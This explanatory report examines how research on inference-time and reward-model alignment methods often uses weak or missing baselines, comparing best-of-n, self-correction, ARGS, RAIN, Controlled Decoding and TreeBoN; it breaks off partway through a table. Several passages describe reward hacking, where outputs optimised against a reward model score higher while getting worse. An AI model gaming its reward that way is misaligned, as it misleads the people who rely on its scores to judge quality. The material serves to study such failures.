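# Weak and missing baselines in research on inference-time and reward-model alignment methods

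## What do these methods do, and what makes a comparison fair?

A language model is a program that continues text. Alignment researchers try to make the continuations helpful, honest and harmless. Some techniques retrain the model. Others, called inference-time alignment methods, leave the model unchanged and alter its outputs while it generates them. Many techniques of both kinds depend on a reward model, a second model that scores the quality of an output.

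A paper that proposes a new technique usually reports that it does better than a simpler alternative, called the baseline. The reported gain means little unless the reader knows what the baseline was and how carefully the researchers ran it. A method that beats a carelessly run baseline may be no better than a better-worded instruction or drawing several outputs and keeping the best one.

### Language models, prompts and sampling

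A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a number for every token in its vocabulary, then converts those numbers into probabilities. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a token that marks the end. The prompt is the text supplied at the start. It can contain a bare question, instructions, worked examples or whole sample conversations, and everything in it shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

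Picking the most probable token at every step gives the same output on every run. For open-ended text, developers more often draw each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give the standard formula. If $u_i$ is the number computed for token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, then

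$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

If a vocabulary has two tokens with values 2 and 1, the first token has a probability of 88% at temperature 0.5, 73% at temperature 1 and 62% at temperature 2. Plain sampling means drawing one output from probabilities like these, with no selection or revision afterwards.

The best temperature for a baseline depends on how its outputs are used. A low temperature often works well for generating a single output, but much less well for a method that chooses among many outputs, because the candidates are nearly identical.

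### How preferences train a reward model

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers estimate one from comparisons. Human raters see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better. The reward model is typically itself a language model, with a final layer that returns a single number in place of token probabilities. Its training usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and outputs $y_a$ and $y_b$ with scores $r(x,y_a)$ and $r(x,y_b)$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_a$ is

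$$\Pr(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_a)}}{e^{r(x,y_a)} + e^{r(x,y_b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b))}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula, by minimising the average of $-\log \Pr(y_a \succ y_b \mid x)$ over all rated pairs, where $y_a$ is the response the rater chose. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance.

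Only the gap between two scores enters the formula, so a score of 3.1 means nothing on its own, and scores from two different reward models are not comparable. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) doubt that a true numerical reward exists at all when people supply only comparisons. They prefer to measure methods by win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons in which a judge favors one method's output, with ties counted as half. A win rate of 50% means the judge favors neither method overall, and a method's win rate depends on which method it is compared against.

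The raters' choices are also noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI researchers who compared summaries agreed with one another about which was better only 73% of the time. A reward model trained on such data is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a method that optimizes hard for its scores can raise them without improving the text, a failure called reward hacking.

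An outcome reward model scores a whole output, while a process reward model scores each step of a solution. Scoring each step is useful in mathematics, where faulty reasoning can still lead to a correct final answer.

### The main families of methods

Best-of-n draws n outputs from a language model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. It needs no retraining. Sriraman and Block describe it as commonly used, as do Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*. In a variant called self-verified best-of-n, the language model itself is prompted to pick the best of its n outputs, without a reward model.

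Self-consistency, also called majority voting, samples several reasoned answers to one question and returns the most common final answer. Xiao and Zhu illustrate it with the probability that exactly one of three coin flips comes up heads. Two lines of reasoning arrive at 3/8 and one at 1/3, so the vote returns 3/8. The method works only where answers can match exactly, so it cannot be applied directly to essays or advice.

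In self-critique, the developer prompts the model for an answer, then for criticism of that answer, then for a rewrite based on the criticism. The last two steps can repeat. Each round requires more calls to the model, each with its own prompt that someone had to write.

Reward-guided decoding uses the reward model before the output is complete. Token-level methods combine each candidate token's probability with a reward score and use the result to choose the next token. Step-level methods generate several possible next steps, keep the ones with high scores and continue from there. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of methods that use reward signals, points out that early token-level methods were slow because they queried the reward model for every candidate token at every position.

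As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Activation steering changes those numbers during generation, commonly by adding a fixed list chosen to push outputs towards a trait such as honesty. It does not change the prompt or the model's parameters.

Training against a reward changes the language model's parameters, usually through reinforcement learning. The model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, to keep outputs close to the kind of text the reward model had learned from. Direct preference optimisation instead trains the language model on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

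### Where the simple baselines came from

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic were early to state clearly that alignment methods could be measured against a plain prompt. They asked whether simple prompting was a "workable baseline for alignment" and concluded that it was. Their 4,600-word prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it ad hoc, before the team had built any of its tests, and nobody optimised it.

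Even so, the prompt made models choose the better response more often on about 200 comparisons the team wrote to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and larger models improved more. The prompt also lowered the toxicity of generated text, although it contained no example of an assistant refusing a harmful request. On programming tests, it made small models worse and the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, somewhat better.

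Askell and colleagues did not regard prompting as a solution. They expected that a prompt might only lead a model to imitate some blend of its training text, and noted that techniques built specifically to reduce toxicity could reduce it much further. Prompting is a good baseline because it takes almost no effort, has a real effect, and should be possible to beat with a more elaborate method.

Best-of-n is slightly older. Stiennon and colleagues used it in 2020 to compare selecting summaries by a reward model with selecting them by ROUGE, an older automatic measure of word overlap. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) then compared it directly with reinforcement learning, using a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web. The team first trained the model to imitate human demonstrations, then tried to improve it with each method, using the same reward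 model. Human raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. They preferred the reinforcement-learned model's answers to that same baseline only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods gave little improvement over best-of-n alone, and the team left reinforcement learning out of its main evaluation.

By the end of 2021, researchers had a prompt baseline and a sampling baseline that were both easy to run, and published evidence that each could be hard to beat.

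### Three claims that need three baselines

"Our method improves alignment" can mean that the method beats doing nothing, that it beats a simple method given the same resources, or that it beats the best known alternative. Papers often do not distinguish between these claims.

Plain sampling from the same model with an ordinary prompt is a sufficient baseline for showing that a method beats doing nothing. The 68% figure for WebGPT is evidence of this kind. It shows that selecting among 64 answers with that reward model helps, but it is a poor reason to prefer best-of-64 to any other way of using 64 times the computation.

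Practitioners usually care whether a new method beats a simple one when both use the same measured amount of computation. A test of this is called a cost-matched comparison. The baseline has to be a good prompt, best-of-n, self-consistency or whatever else a competent developer would try in an afternoon. Choosing the unit of computation is difficult. Sriraman and Block count the outputs drawn from the model, which is convenient for theory but treats short and long outputs alike. Counting tokens is better, and calls to the reward model should be counted too.

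A fair comparison also has to count the computation used in training. Stiennon and colleagues spent roughly 320 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor) on reinforcement learning for their larger model. Generating each summary then took no more computation than before. Best-of-n skips this training but generates extra samples for every question, so which method uses less computation overall depends on how many questions the system will answer. Nakano and colleagues found some benefit from reinforcement learning when little computation was available at the time of use, so their result does not show that best-of-n is better at every budget.

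A paper that claims to beat the best known alternative needs to compare against it, preferably by rerunning it on the same model and the same test. Figures copied from another paper are a weak substitute. Nakano and colleagues reported that raters preferred the answers of their best WebGPT model to the top-voted answers on a Reddit forum 69% of the time, against 23% for the best earlier system. They added that the earlier system used substantially less computation than even their smallest model. Given so large a gap, WebGPT was surely the better system, but the comparison does little to show which of its components made it better.

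The third claim does not imply the second. If the best published rival was never compared with best-of-n, a new method can beat that rival and still lose to best-of-n. A series of papers can each improve on the previous one without any of them showing that its method beats best-of-n, a comparison the first paper should have included.

### Five ways to get a gain that the idea did not cause

Even with the right kind of baseline, a method can come out ahead for reasons unrelated to the idea in the paper's title.

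The most basic reason a method can beat its baseline is that it uses more computation. Several attempts at a question will often contain a better answer than one attempt, whatever procedure organises them. Nakano and colleagues list this first among the possible reasons why best-of-n beat reinforcement learning in their experiments. Suppose a critique-and-rewrite loop calls the model nine times and scores 70%, while a single call scores 62%. A majority vote over nine ordinary answers would have scored 71%, but nobody ran it. Extra computation could therefore explain the whole gain, but only a baseline that uses as much computation as the loop can reveal this, and plain sampling uses much less.

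A method's prompts may also contain more information than the baseline's. For example, a critique prompt might mention that graders deduct marks for missing safety warnings, while the baseline prompt contains only the user's question. Researchers can check for this effect by adding the extra sentence to the baseline prompt and rerunning the test. Askell and colleagues found that the effect can be strong on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Their general-purpose prompt, written before TruthfulQA was available, raised the largest models' scores slightly, but a prompt made of TruthfulQA examples raised scores far more. They concluded that the weakness the test had exposed was not a difficult alignment problem in its own right. A sophisticated method whose prompt happened to include such examples would have looked very effective.

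A comparison can also be unfair because the baseline is untuned. Researchers tend to spend much more time tuning their own method than the baseline. Suppose a team tries forty wordings of its own prompt, runs the baseline once at the default temperature and finishes three points ahead. That lead could come from the extra tuning. A tuned baseline is one whose prompt and settings the researchers chose on held-out data with the same effort as the method's. The WebGPT team did something close to this for its imitation-trained model. They adjusted the temperature and the length of training, and reported that this alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between that model and the one trained with reinforcement learning. Small choices of presentation can matter as much. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Askell and colleagues found that formatting changed the scores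 much more than their alignment prompt did.

The number of samples in best-of-n is a setting, and the method performs below its potential with too few samples and becomes prone to reward hacking with too many. A paper that reports best-of-n at only one arbitrary n therefore doesn't test it properly. Sriraman and Block observe that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better than a more complicated replacement, in either quality or the number of samples needed, in the experiments of the earlier paper that proposed the replacement.

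A fourth source of false gains is using the same reward model to select outputs and to judge the result. Selecting outputs by their score raises the average score even if the text is no better. For example, if a reward model assigned random numbers between 0 and 1, single outputs would average 0.5 and the best of nine would average 0.9. Real reward models are much better than random, but the problem remains. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers to optimise the same reward model with increasing strength, and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under stronger optimisation human preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

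In their experiments on the number of samples, Nakano and colleagues took the sensible precaution of measuring results with a separate "validation" reward model, trained on a different portion of the data. They checked this model against human raters and found that it predicted human preference well for best-of-n. They limited that finding to cases without reinforcement learning, so a second reward model helps but does not fully replace human judges.

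Finally, a method may produce longer outputs. Human raters and reward models tend to favour length, at least up to a point, and almost any procedure that asks for additions or corrections will lengthen a text. In an invented example, a self-critique method lengthens answers from 150 words to 260 and wins 60% of comparisons, but a baseline prompt that asks for more detail would win just as many. Stiennon and colleagues restricted their data to posts whose human-written summaries ran from 24 to 48 tokens to limit the influence of length, yet found that their trained models still learned to write longer summaries. Their larger reward model was also biased towards length. When human editors had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76% of the time.

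A longer summary can be better because it covers more of the original, so correcting for length is not straightforward. Stiennon and colleagues reported results with and without the correction. Length explained about a third of their larger model's advantage over one trained only on human-written summaries. With length held equal, people still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly five percentage points less than without the correction.

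## How often do published papers leave out or weaken simple baselines?

Nobody seems to have published a count that covers the whole field. The nearest thing is a survey of self-correction research, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, in which Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) concluded that many papers do not compare their method with a strong baseline. They did not say how many, but they classified 20 experiments by the kind of comparison each one made, which allows a partial count. Three papers on decoding methods, examined one at a time, add a little more evidence. Weak comparisons are common in both sets, but neither set gives a rate for the field.

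### What a survey of self-correction found

Kamoi and colleagues use "self-correction" for any procedure in which a language model revises an output during inference. In the simplest case, self-critique, the model gets only further prompts. The term also covers revision using a search engine or code interpreter, and revision by models trained for the task. The survey mainly covers work published up to May 2024, before OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to recognise its own mistakes as it reasons.

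In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues mainly criticize researchers for asking whether models can correct their own mistakes without defining success. Success could mean that a model improves its answer unaided, that it does so with outside help, or that its final answer is better than other methods would produce. These claims need different experiments. To show improvement, researchers must start from what the survey calls the best possible initial response, one produced with real effort and with any tool, document or training that the correction step will also have. Otherwise, they credit the correction step with gains from information that the model could have used the first time. To show that correction beats other methods, they can start from a poor first answer, but they must compare the result with strong competitors, such as self-consistency or drawing several outputs and ranking them.

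The 20 experiments come from 15 papers, because some papers contain more than one kind of experiment. Kamoi and colleagues give no totals, but their entries add up as follows.

| Category | What the correction step had that the first answer lacked | Reported success | Reported failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Nothing: same model, same information | 3 | 3 |
| Fair, with extra information | Only help that could not easily have improved the first answer | 6 | 0 |
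| Unfair, with extra information | Help that could have improved the first answer | 2 | 0 |
| Oracle | The correct answer, or feedback based on it | 3 | 0 |
| Cross-model | A different model | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 17 | 3 |

Five of the 17 successes have a defect that is obvious from their category: three used the correct answer, and two withheld useful help from the first answer. Kamoi and colleagues point out elsewhere in the survey that two of the three successes in the intrinsic category began with weak prompts.

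One of the two is Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model alternates between giving itself feedback and rewriting its answer. For some tasks, the paper generated the first answers with instructions or worked examples that did not fit the task, including examples with the wrong labels, but used appropriate instructions for the correction step. Some of the reported gain could therefore have come from fixing errors caused by the poor initial prompts.

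The other is the revision step of Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. The model first answered without any instruction to avoid harm, and then received prompts to criticise and remove harmful content. An instruction to be harmless in the original prompt might have achieved much of the same improvement. This criticism seems fair if someone cites the result as evidence that models can correct themselves. It is less fair to the original project, which used the revised answers as training data, so a bad first answer did no damage as long as the revision was good.

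The experiments that used correct answers have a more basic problem, which is that nobody using the system on new questions would have the answer key. Kamoi and colleagues therefore consider such experiments unable to support any of the three claims. In RCI, another 2023 method, the researchers used the answer key to stop revising as soon as an answer was right, which hides the cases in which revision would have made a right answer wrong. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and revision then fixes 10 wrong answers and makes 12 right ones wrong. The true score after revision is 68, but a researcher who revises only the wrong answers would report 80.

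Four of the five successes that relied on prompting were flawed by either weak prompts or the use of answer keys. The exception is Chain-of-Verification, which its developers tested on questions whose answers come in separate parts, such as a request to name politicians born in New York. The model can check each name separately, which is easier than writing a correct list. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that no major study had shown that self-correction by prompting alone works on general tasks under fair conditions.

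Of the 17 reported successes, seven had a weak first prompt, access to the answer or an unfair advantage in information. Three more used a different model to make or guide the correction, so they cannot show that a model improves its own best answer. The remaining seven had none of these problems.

### A fair starting point is not a strong baseline

Even these seven comparisons may be weaker than they sound. In this survey, a comparison is "fair" if the researchers gave the first answer a reasonable chance, whether or not they compared the method with anything else.

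A self-correction experiment can be fair in Kamoi and colleagues' sense and still leave open whether the method is worth using. In code generation, for example, a model writes a program, a code interpreter runs it, and the model uses the error messages to fix it. Kamoi and colleagues class this as fair because there is no easy way to use an interpreter before a program exists. That is reasonable if the question is whether the program improved. But a developer could also use the interpreter without self-correction, by generating ten programs, running them all and keeping one that passes the available tests. Kamoi and colleagues list this sort of ranking with external tools among the baselines that self-correction should be compared with.

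Search engines are easier to include in a baseline, because a model can consult one before it answers. The survey lists four experiments that checked answers against web search or Wikipedia. In two of them, which used CRITIC and FLARE, the model could also search when it wrote its first answer. In the other two, which used RARR and ReFeed, only the correction step could search, so the gains combine the effects of searching and correcting. A baseline that searches first and answers once would separate the two effects.

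A baseline can also be weak because it received less training. In some experiments on a method called self-corrective learning, the correcting model received more training than the model that wrote the first answer. An equally well-trained model might have produced answers just as good without correction.

In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues found too few strong comparisons to determine whether self-correction beats other methods. Each round of self-correction calls the model several more times, so they argue that competing methods should also get additional calls. They credit four papers with such comparisons. Two of these, including the CRITIC paper, used self-consistency. The other two concerned code generation and used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs is correct. The survey's claim that "many" studies lack strong baselines is credible, given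 how closely Kamoi and colleagues examined individual experiments, but a count would have made it more useful.

Counting the papers that leave out or weaken simple baselines is difficult because one paper can meet the standard on one task and miss it on another. The RCI paper compares its corrected answers with several other methods on computer tasks, but only with the model's own first answers on arithmetic. In the CRITIC paper, the arithmetic experiments tested whether tools improve an answer, while those on removing toxic language tested whether the method beats its rivals. Giving each paper a single yes or no would ignore some of its experiments, so it is better to count experiments, although those from the same paper are not independent. Reflexion, for example, accounts for three of the 20 entries, including two of the three that used correct answers.

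Multi-agent debate, in which several models or copies of a model discuss a question before settling on an answer, has a similar problem. Papers on debate have tested their methods on datasets that overlap little and against different baselines, so their gains are hard to compare. The natural baselines are self-consistency and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step before it answers), both of which are easy to run with a single model.

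### Three decoding papers

No survey of this kind seems to exist for decoding methods, so finding out which baselines researchers used means checking individual papers. The three papers considered here all propose ways to steer a model while it generates text.

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) combines a reward model's score with the language model's preference for each candidate token. *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) has the language model evaluate its own unfinished text and back up when the text looks harmful. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate scorer to predict the final reward from an unfinished output, then uses it to choose tokens or blocks of tokens.

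The table records which simple baselines each team ran. "No" means the team reported no such comparison. "Not stated" means the team ran baselines but did not explain how it chose their settings.

| Paper | Plain sampling | Instruction prompt | Self-critique | Best-of-n | Cost matched | Baselines tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanov and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No | Not stated for sampling; default settings for reinforcement learning |
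| Li and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Self-verified only | No | Not stated |
| Mudgal and colleagues | Yes | None in main text | None in main text | Yes | In one of eight experiments | Yes |
| Total | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3, plus one self-verified | 0 of 3 throughout | 1 of 3 |

All three teams showed that their method could beat an ordinary output from the same model. Only Mudgal and colleagues compared theirs with best-of-n using a reward model, and only they reported a serious effort to tune the baselines.

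#### ARGS: a reward model, but no best-of-n

The ARGS paper's omission of best-of-n is hard to excuse, because Khanov and colleagues already had the language model and reward model it requires. They also cited the OpenAI papers on summarisation and WebGPT, which had used best-of-n years earlier. Their baselines were four ways of producing a single output: greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token; two forms of random sampling; and contrastive search, another rule for choosing tokens.

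The omission matters more because the team measured average reward with the same reward model that guided the method, so some increase was to be expected. A best-of-n baseline would have shown how much of the roughly 20% increase over greedy decoding was available without a new algorithm.

Khanov and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge 300 pairs of responses, which is a more independent test. The abstract reports that ARGS won or tied 64.33% of its comparisons with greedy decoding, but greedy decoding was the easiest of the four baselines to beat by GPT-4's judgement. Against sampling from the 40 most probable tokens, ARGS won or tied only 54.33% of the time (163 of 300 pairs) and lost the other 137. The paper does not separate ties from wins, but if more than 26 of the 163 were ties, ARGS lost to ordinary sampling more often than it won. Ties could easily have been that common, since GPT-4 scored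 each response from 1 to 10.

The tuning was also uneven. The team chose ARGS's two main settings by their average reward on validation data, but gave a single group of settings for the sampling baselines without saying how it chose them. It also compared ARGS with a model trained by reinforcement learning, using a software package's default configuration for that training. ARGS's average reward was slightly higher, at 5.98 against 5.88. Some tuning of the reinforcement learning could plausibly have closed a gap that small.

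The cost of ARGS is harder to pin down than the paper suggests. Khanov and colleagues give the cost of adding one token as

$$T_{\text{LM}} + k \cdot T_r$$

where $T_{\text{LM}}$ is the cost of one step of the language model, $T_r$ is the cost of scoring one candidate with the reward model, and $k$ is the number of candidates, usually 10. They report that generation took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters. But the reward models in that set of experiments had only 125 or 350 million parameters. In the main experiment, the team built the reward model from the same 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the text. If a step of each costs about the same, the formula gives 11 units per token, against one for greedy decoding.

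Best-of-n with those two models would use roughly two units of computation per token for each sample, one to write it and one to score it. By this rough estimate, the computation ARGS used in its main experiment would have been enough for best-of-5. Running the scoring in parallel could shorten the wait but would not reduce the computation.

#### RAIN: 500 samples and a weak judge

Li and colleagues compared their method, RAIN, with a sampling baseline that had the advantage of far more computation. They drew 500 outputs from the model and had the same model pick the one it preferred. This took 500 times as long as generating a single output, while RAIN took about four times as long on the larger models they timed. On LLaMA 30B, an open model from Meta, GPT-4 judged 88.1% of the selected answers harmless, against 82.2% for single answers and 97.0% for RAIN.

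So extra computation alone does not explain RAIN's advantage. But the baseline's judge was a serious weakness. When Li and colleagues measured how accurately each model recognised harmful answers, the two smallest models, with 7 billion parameters, were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Choosing among 500 answers with such a judge is close to choosing at random, and the results are consistent with that. Harmlessness stayed at 64.4% for one of these models and rose from 81.2% to 81.7% for the other. RAIN improved both models by about five percentage points with the same poor judge, which counts in its favour. But the experiment provides little evidence about how well sampling works with a competent judge.

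The scoring may have weakened the baseline even on the larger model, which judged correctly 81% of the time. In RAIN, the model chooses between "harmful" and "harmless" twice, with the order of the options swapped, and the program averages the results. An answer can therefore score only −1, 0 or 1. If the baseline used the same scores, many of the 500 candidates would have tied for the top score, and 20 samples might have done as well as 500. Li and colleagues report results only for 500 samples, so we can't tell.

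RAIN was meant to work without preference data, which is a reason to leave out a trained reward model but not a prompting baseline. Its evaluation prompt tells the model to look for harm, but the paper reports no baseline in which the original prompt asks for a harmless answer. Kamoi and colleagues criticised the same imbalance in Constitutional AI.

The gap is particularly noticeable on TruthfulQA, where RAIN raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 68.5% to 72.8% but was compared only with ordinary outputs. Li and colleagues cited Askell and colleagues as a precedent for their evaluation method, but did not try the kind of prompt baseline that had raised TruthfulQA scores in that paper.

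#### Controlled Decoding: a strong baseline that won

Of the three teams, Mudgal and colleagues made the most careful comparison. They ran best-of-n with a range of values for n and trained their reinforcement-learning and preference-optimisation baselines several times. In the experiments on response length, they report varying the learning rates and the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. They also gave the two preference-optimisation methods fresh outputs to learn from during training, to make the comparison fairer. They used a larger language model to judge helpfulness, harmlessness and summary quality, rather than relying on the reward model that had guided the methods.

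Comparing against a strong baseline, best-of-n, changed the conclusion of Mudgal and colleagues' paper. In their main experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness and on summaries, their method did not match best-of-n. They say so plainly in the text but not in the abstract, and in their list of contributions they claim a significant improvement over existing controlled decoding methods, which can also be true. If they had left best-of-n out, as Khanov and colleagues did, the paper would have looked like a clearer success.

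Most of the comparisons in this paper hold something other than cost equal. The team plotted each method's performance against its KL divergence, a measure of how far its outputs have drifted from those of the original model. For best-of-n, they used a known upper limit on that drift:

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This drift is about 0.96 for best-of-6 and 2.93 for best-of-50. Comparing methods at equal drift is sensible because a method that drifts further has more opportunity for reward hacking, but it doesn't show which method uses less computation. In a test where the goal was to write longer replies, the team's method needed only 6 candidates per block of text to match best-of-50 in both length and drift. The plot shows the two side by side, although the team's method uses much less computation.

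Only the last of the paper's eight experiments fixes the amount of parallel generation, and it measures this by the number of candidates, which leaves out the computation needed to run the scorer. This is better than no matching. In the other experiments, the lack of matching often puts the proposed method at a disadvantage. Unmatched computation is therefore a poor guide to which side had the advantage. For example, Khanov and colleagues gave their baselines less computation than their method, while Li and colleagues gave theirs over a hundred times more.

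### The missing prompt, and how much to read into it

None of the three teams reported the simplest baseline, putting an instruction in the prompt, at least in the main text of their papers. This is partly defensible because several of the models were small, and some had little or no training in following instructions. Given Askell and colleagues' results by model size, an instruction might have done little for the 1.3-billion-parameter model in some of the ARGS experiments. Khanov and colleagues had also trained most of their models on preferred responses, which should already have taught the models some of the behaviour that a prompt would be used to get.

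The defence is much weaker for RAIN, whose best results came from models with 30 billion parameters or more. Li and colleagues relied on those models to understand an instruction about harm when judging answers, so the models could probably make some use of a similar instruction when writing answers.

None of these totals is a reliable estimate of a rate. Kamoi and colleagues chose experiments they considered representative of different approaches instead of sampling at random. The three decoding papers are not a random sample either, and three is very few. Even if 63% of decoding papers included a prompt baseline, three papers picked at random would all lack one about 5% of the time. All three also appeared before 2025, so they can't show whether practice has improved since.

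The totals also leave out papers whose main contribution is a new reward model. Those papers need different baselines: an ordinary, well-tuned Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data, a language model prompted as a judge, and a check on whether the new model simply gives longer answers higher scores. Neither the self-correction survey nor the three decoding papers can show how often researchers include these baselines.

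## Does reward-guided decoding beat best-of-n sampling?

Best-of-n uses the reward model to score only finished answers. Reward-guided decoding uses it while the language model is still writing, which should be more efficient because it can abandon a bad answer after one paragraph. But most reward models are trained on finished answers and may score partial ones inaccurately.

Few studies compare reward-guided decoding with best-of-n sampling at equal compute. In most of those comparisons, an outside judge rates them about equally. The TreeBoN method is the main exception, and most of its lead seems to come from a second scoring model that best-of-n did not have.

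### What best-of-n achieves on its own

The win rate of best-of-n against plain sampling follows a simple formula if the same reward model also acts as the judge and no two outputs tie. Put the n candidates together with the single output they compete against. These are n + 1 independent draws from the same model, so each is equally likely to have the highest score. Best-of-n loses only if the opposing output is the highest of them all, which has a probability of 1/(n + 1). Therefore

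$$\text{win rate} = 1 - \frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

By the same argument, best-of-m beats best-of-n with probability m/(m + n).

| n | Win rate, same reward model as judge | Win rate, judge who disagrees on a quarter of pairs | Upper limit on divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 58.3% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 65.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 72.1% | 1.84 |

The formula holds for any reward model, even one that gives out random scores.

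An outside judge gives lower win rates because it sometimes disagrees with the reward model about which output is better. The third column assumes that the two disagree on 25% of pairs, however far apart the scores are, which caps the win rate at 75%. In practice, judges agree with the reward model more often when the gap in quality is large, which helps best-of-n. But a larger pool is also more likely to contain an output that the reward model badly overrates. For the best-of-64 answers in WebGPT, the formula gives 98.5%, but human raters preferred them only 68% of the time.

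The last column is the limit on KL divergence, or drift from the original model, that Mudgal and colleagues used in their plots. To see where it comes from, rank the original model's outputs by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The winner of n draws has rank $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, so best-of-n makes an output at that rank $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that best-of-n returns:

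$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The true value is lower if outputs or scores repeat. The limit grows slowly, reaching only 3.86 at n = 128.

### Guiding a text before it is finished

ARGS, the token-level method from the previous section, appends each candidate token to the text so far and scores each result with the reward model. It multiplies this reward by a fixed weight, adds the language model's score for the token, and uses the totals to choose the next token.

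CARDS generates text in segments of a few words or more. According to *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), it ends a segment when the language model becomes very uncertain about the next token, treating that point as the end of a unit of meaning. The reward model scores the text so far, and CARDS either keeps the new segment or discards it and draws another, so the number of tokens it will need is unpredictable.

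Speculative Rejection starts like best-of-n, by generating many outputs in parallel. It pauses partway, scores the partial outputs and drops the lowest-scoring ones. It then completes the remaining outputs and returns the one with the highest final score.

Qiu and colleagues' method, TreeBoN, replaces the outputs it drops. With its usual settings and a limit of 192 tokens, the language model first generates 128 openings of 48 tokens each. TreeBoN keeps the best 32 and continues each in four different ways, which brings the total back to 128. It repeats this step twice, extending the outputs to 144 tokens and then to 192, and a reward model picks the best finished answer. The language model generates as many tokens as it would for best-of-128.

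All four methods need sensible scores for unfinished text. Qiu and colleagues tracked one reward model's score through an answer about statistical variance. The score fell by 6.1 points at a sentence that introduced a formula, then rose by 4.1 two lines later, when the explanation of the symbols began. A program that pruned between those two points could have discarded a good answer. Qiu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the score of the first third of an answer and the score of the whole, although they tested this on answers to a single prompt.

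For pruning, TreeBoN therefore uses a language model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Such a model gives higher probabilities than its starting model to text that people prefer, so the ratio of the two probabilities can serve as a score. For the first $K$ tokens of an answer $y$ to prompt $x$, TreeBoN uses

$$r_{\text{partial}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{k} \log \frac{\pi^*(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

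where $\pi^*$ is the DPO model and $\pi$ is the model that writes the text. The factor $1/k$ gives the earliest tokens the most weight.

### What token-level guidance costs

For a 200-token answer, reward-guided decoding that scores ten candidates at every token makes 2,000 calls to the reward model, while best-of-16 makes 16. The calls differ in size, so this 125-fold ratio does not measure the difference in compute.

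Suppose the language model and the reward model are the same size, and reading a token takes as much compute as writing one. For 200-token answers, best-of-16 writes 3,200 tokens and scores the same number, for a total of 6,400. Guided decoding with 10 candidates per token writes 200 tokens, but if the reward model rereads the whole answer so far for every candidate, it scores 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 201,000. The same compute would be enough for best-of-503.

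The reward model can avoid most of that rereading by storing its intermediate results, so that each candidate adds only one token of work. Guidance then takes 2,200 units in total, enough for best-of-5, as in the earlier estimate for ARGS. The appropriate baseline for the same algorithm could therefore be best-of-5 or best-of-500, depending on the implementation. Even the efficient version must finish a round of scoring before choosing each of its 200 tokens, whereas best-of-16 can write and score its outputs in parallel.

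### TreeBoN's lead over best-of-128

Qiu and colleagues tested TreeBoN on models built from Llama 3 8B. They took 100 prompts from each of four datasets, ran each test three times, and had GPT-4 compare TreeBoN's answers with those of best-of-128. The standard error of each win rate was just under three percentage points.

TreeBoN did best when answers had to be short. Guided by the stronger of two DPO models, it won 61–65% of comparisons at a limit of 192 tokens and 55–58% at 768. With the other DPO model, its win rate fell from 61–64% to 47–52%, so it had no advantage at the longest limit.

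The most informative experiment separates the effect of the tree from that of the scorer. The figures below are win rates against ordinary best-of-128 on AlpacaFarm, one of the datasets, using the stronger DPO model.

| Method | 192 tokens | 384 tokens | 576 tokens | 768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search with the ordinary reward model | 50.5% | 51.7% | 51.3% | 53.0% |
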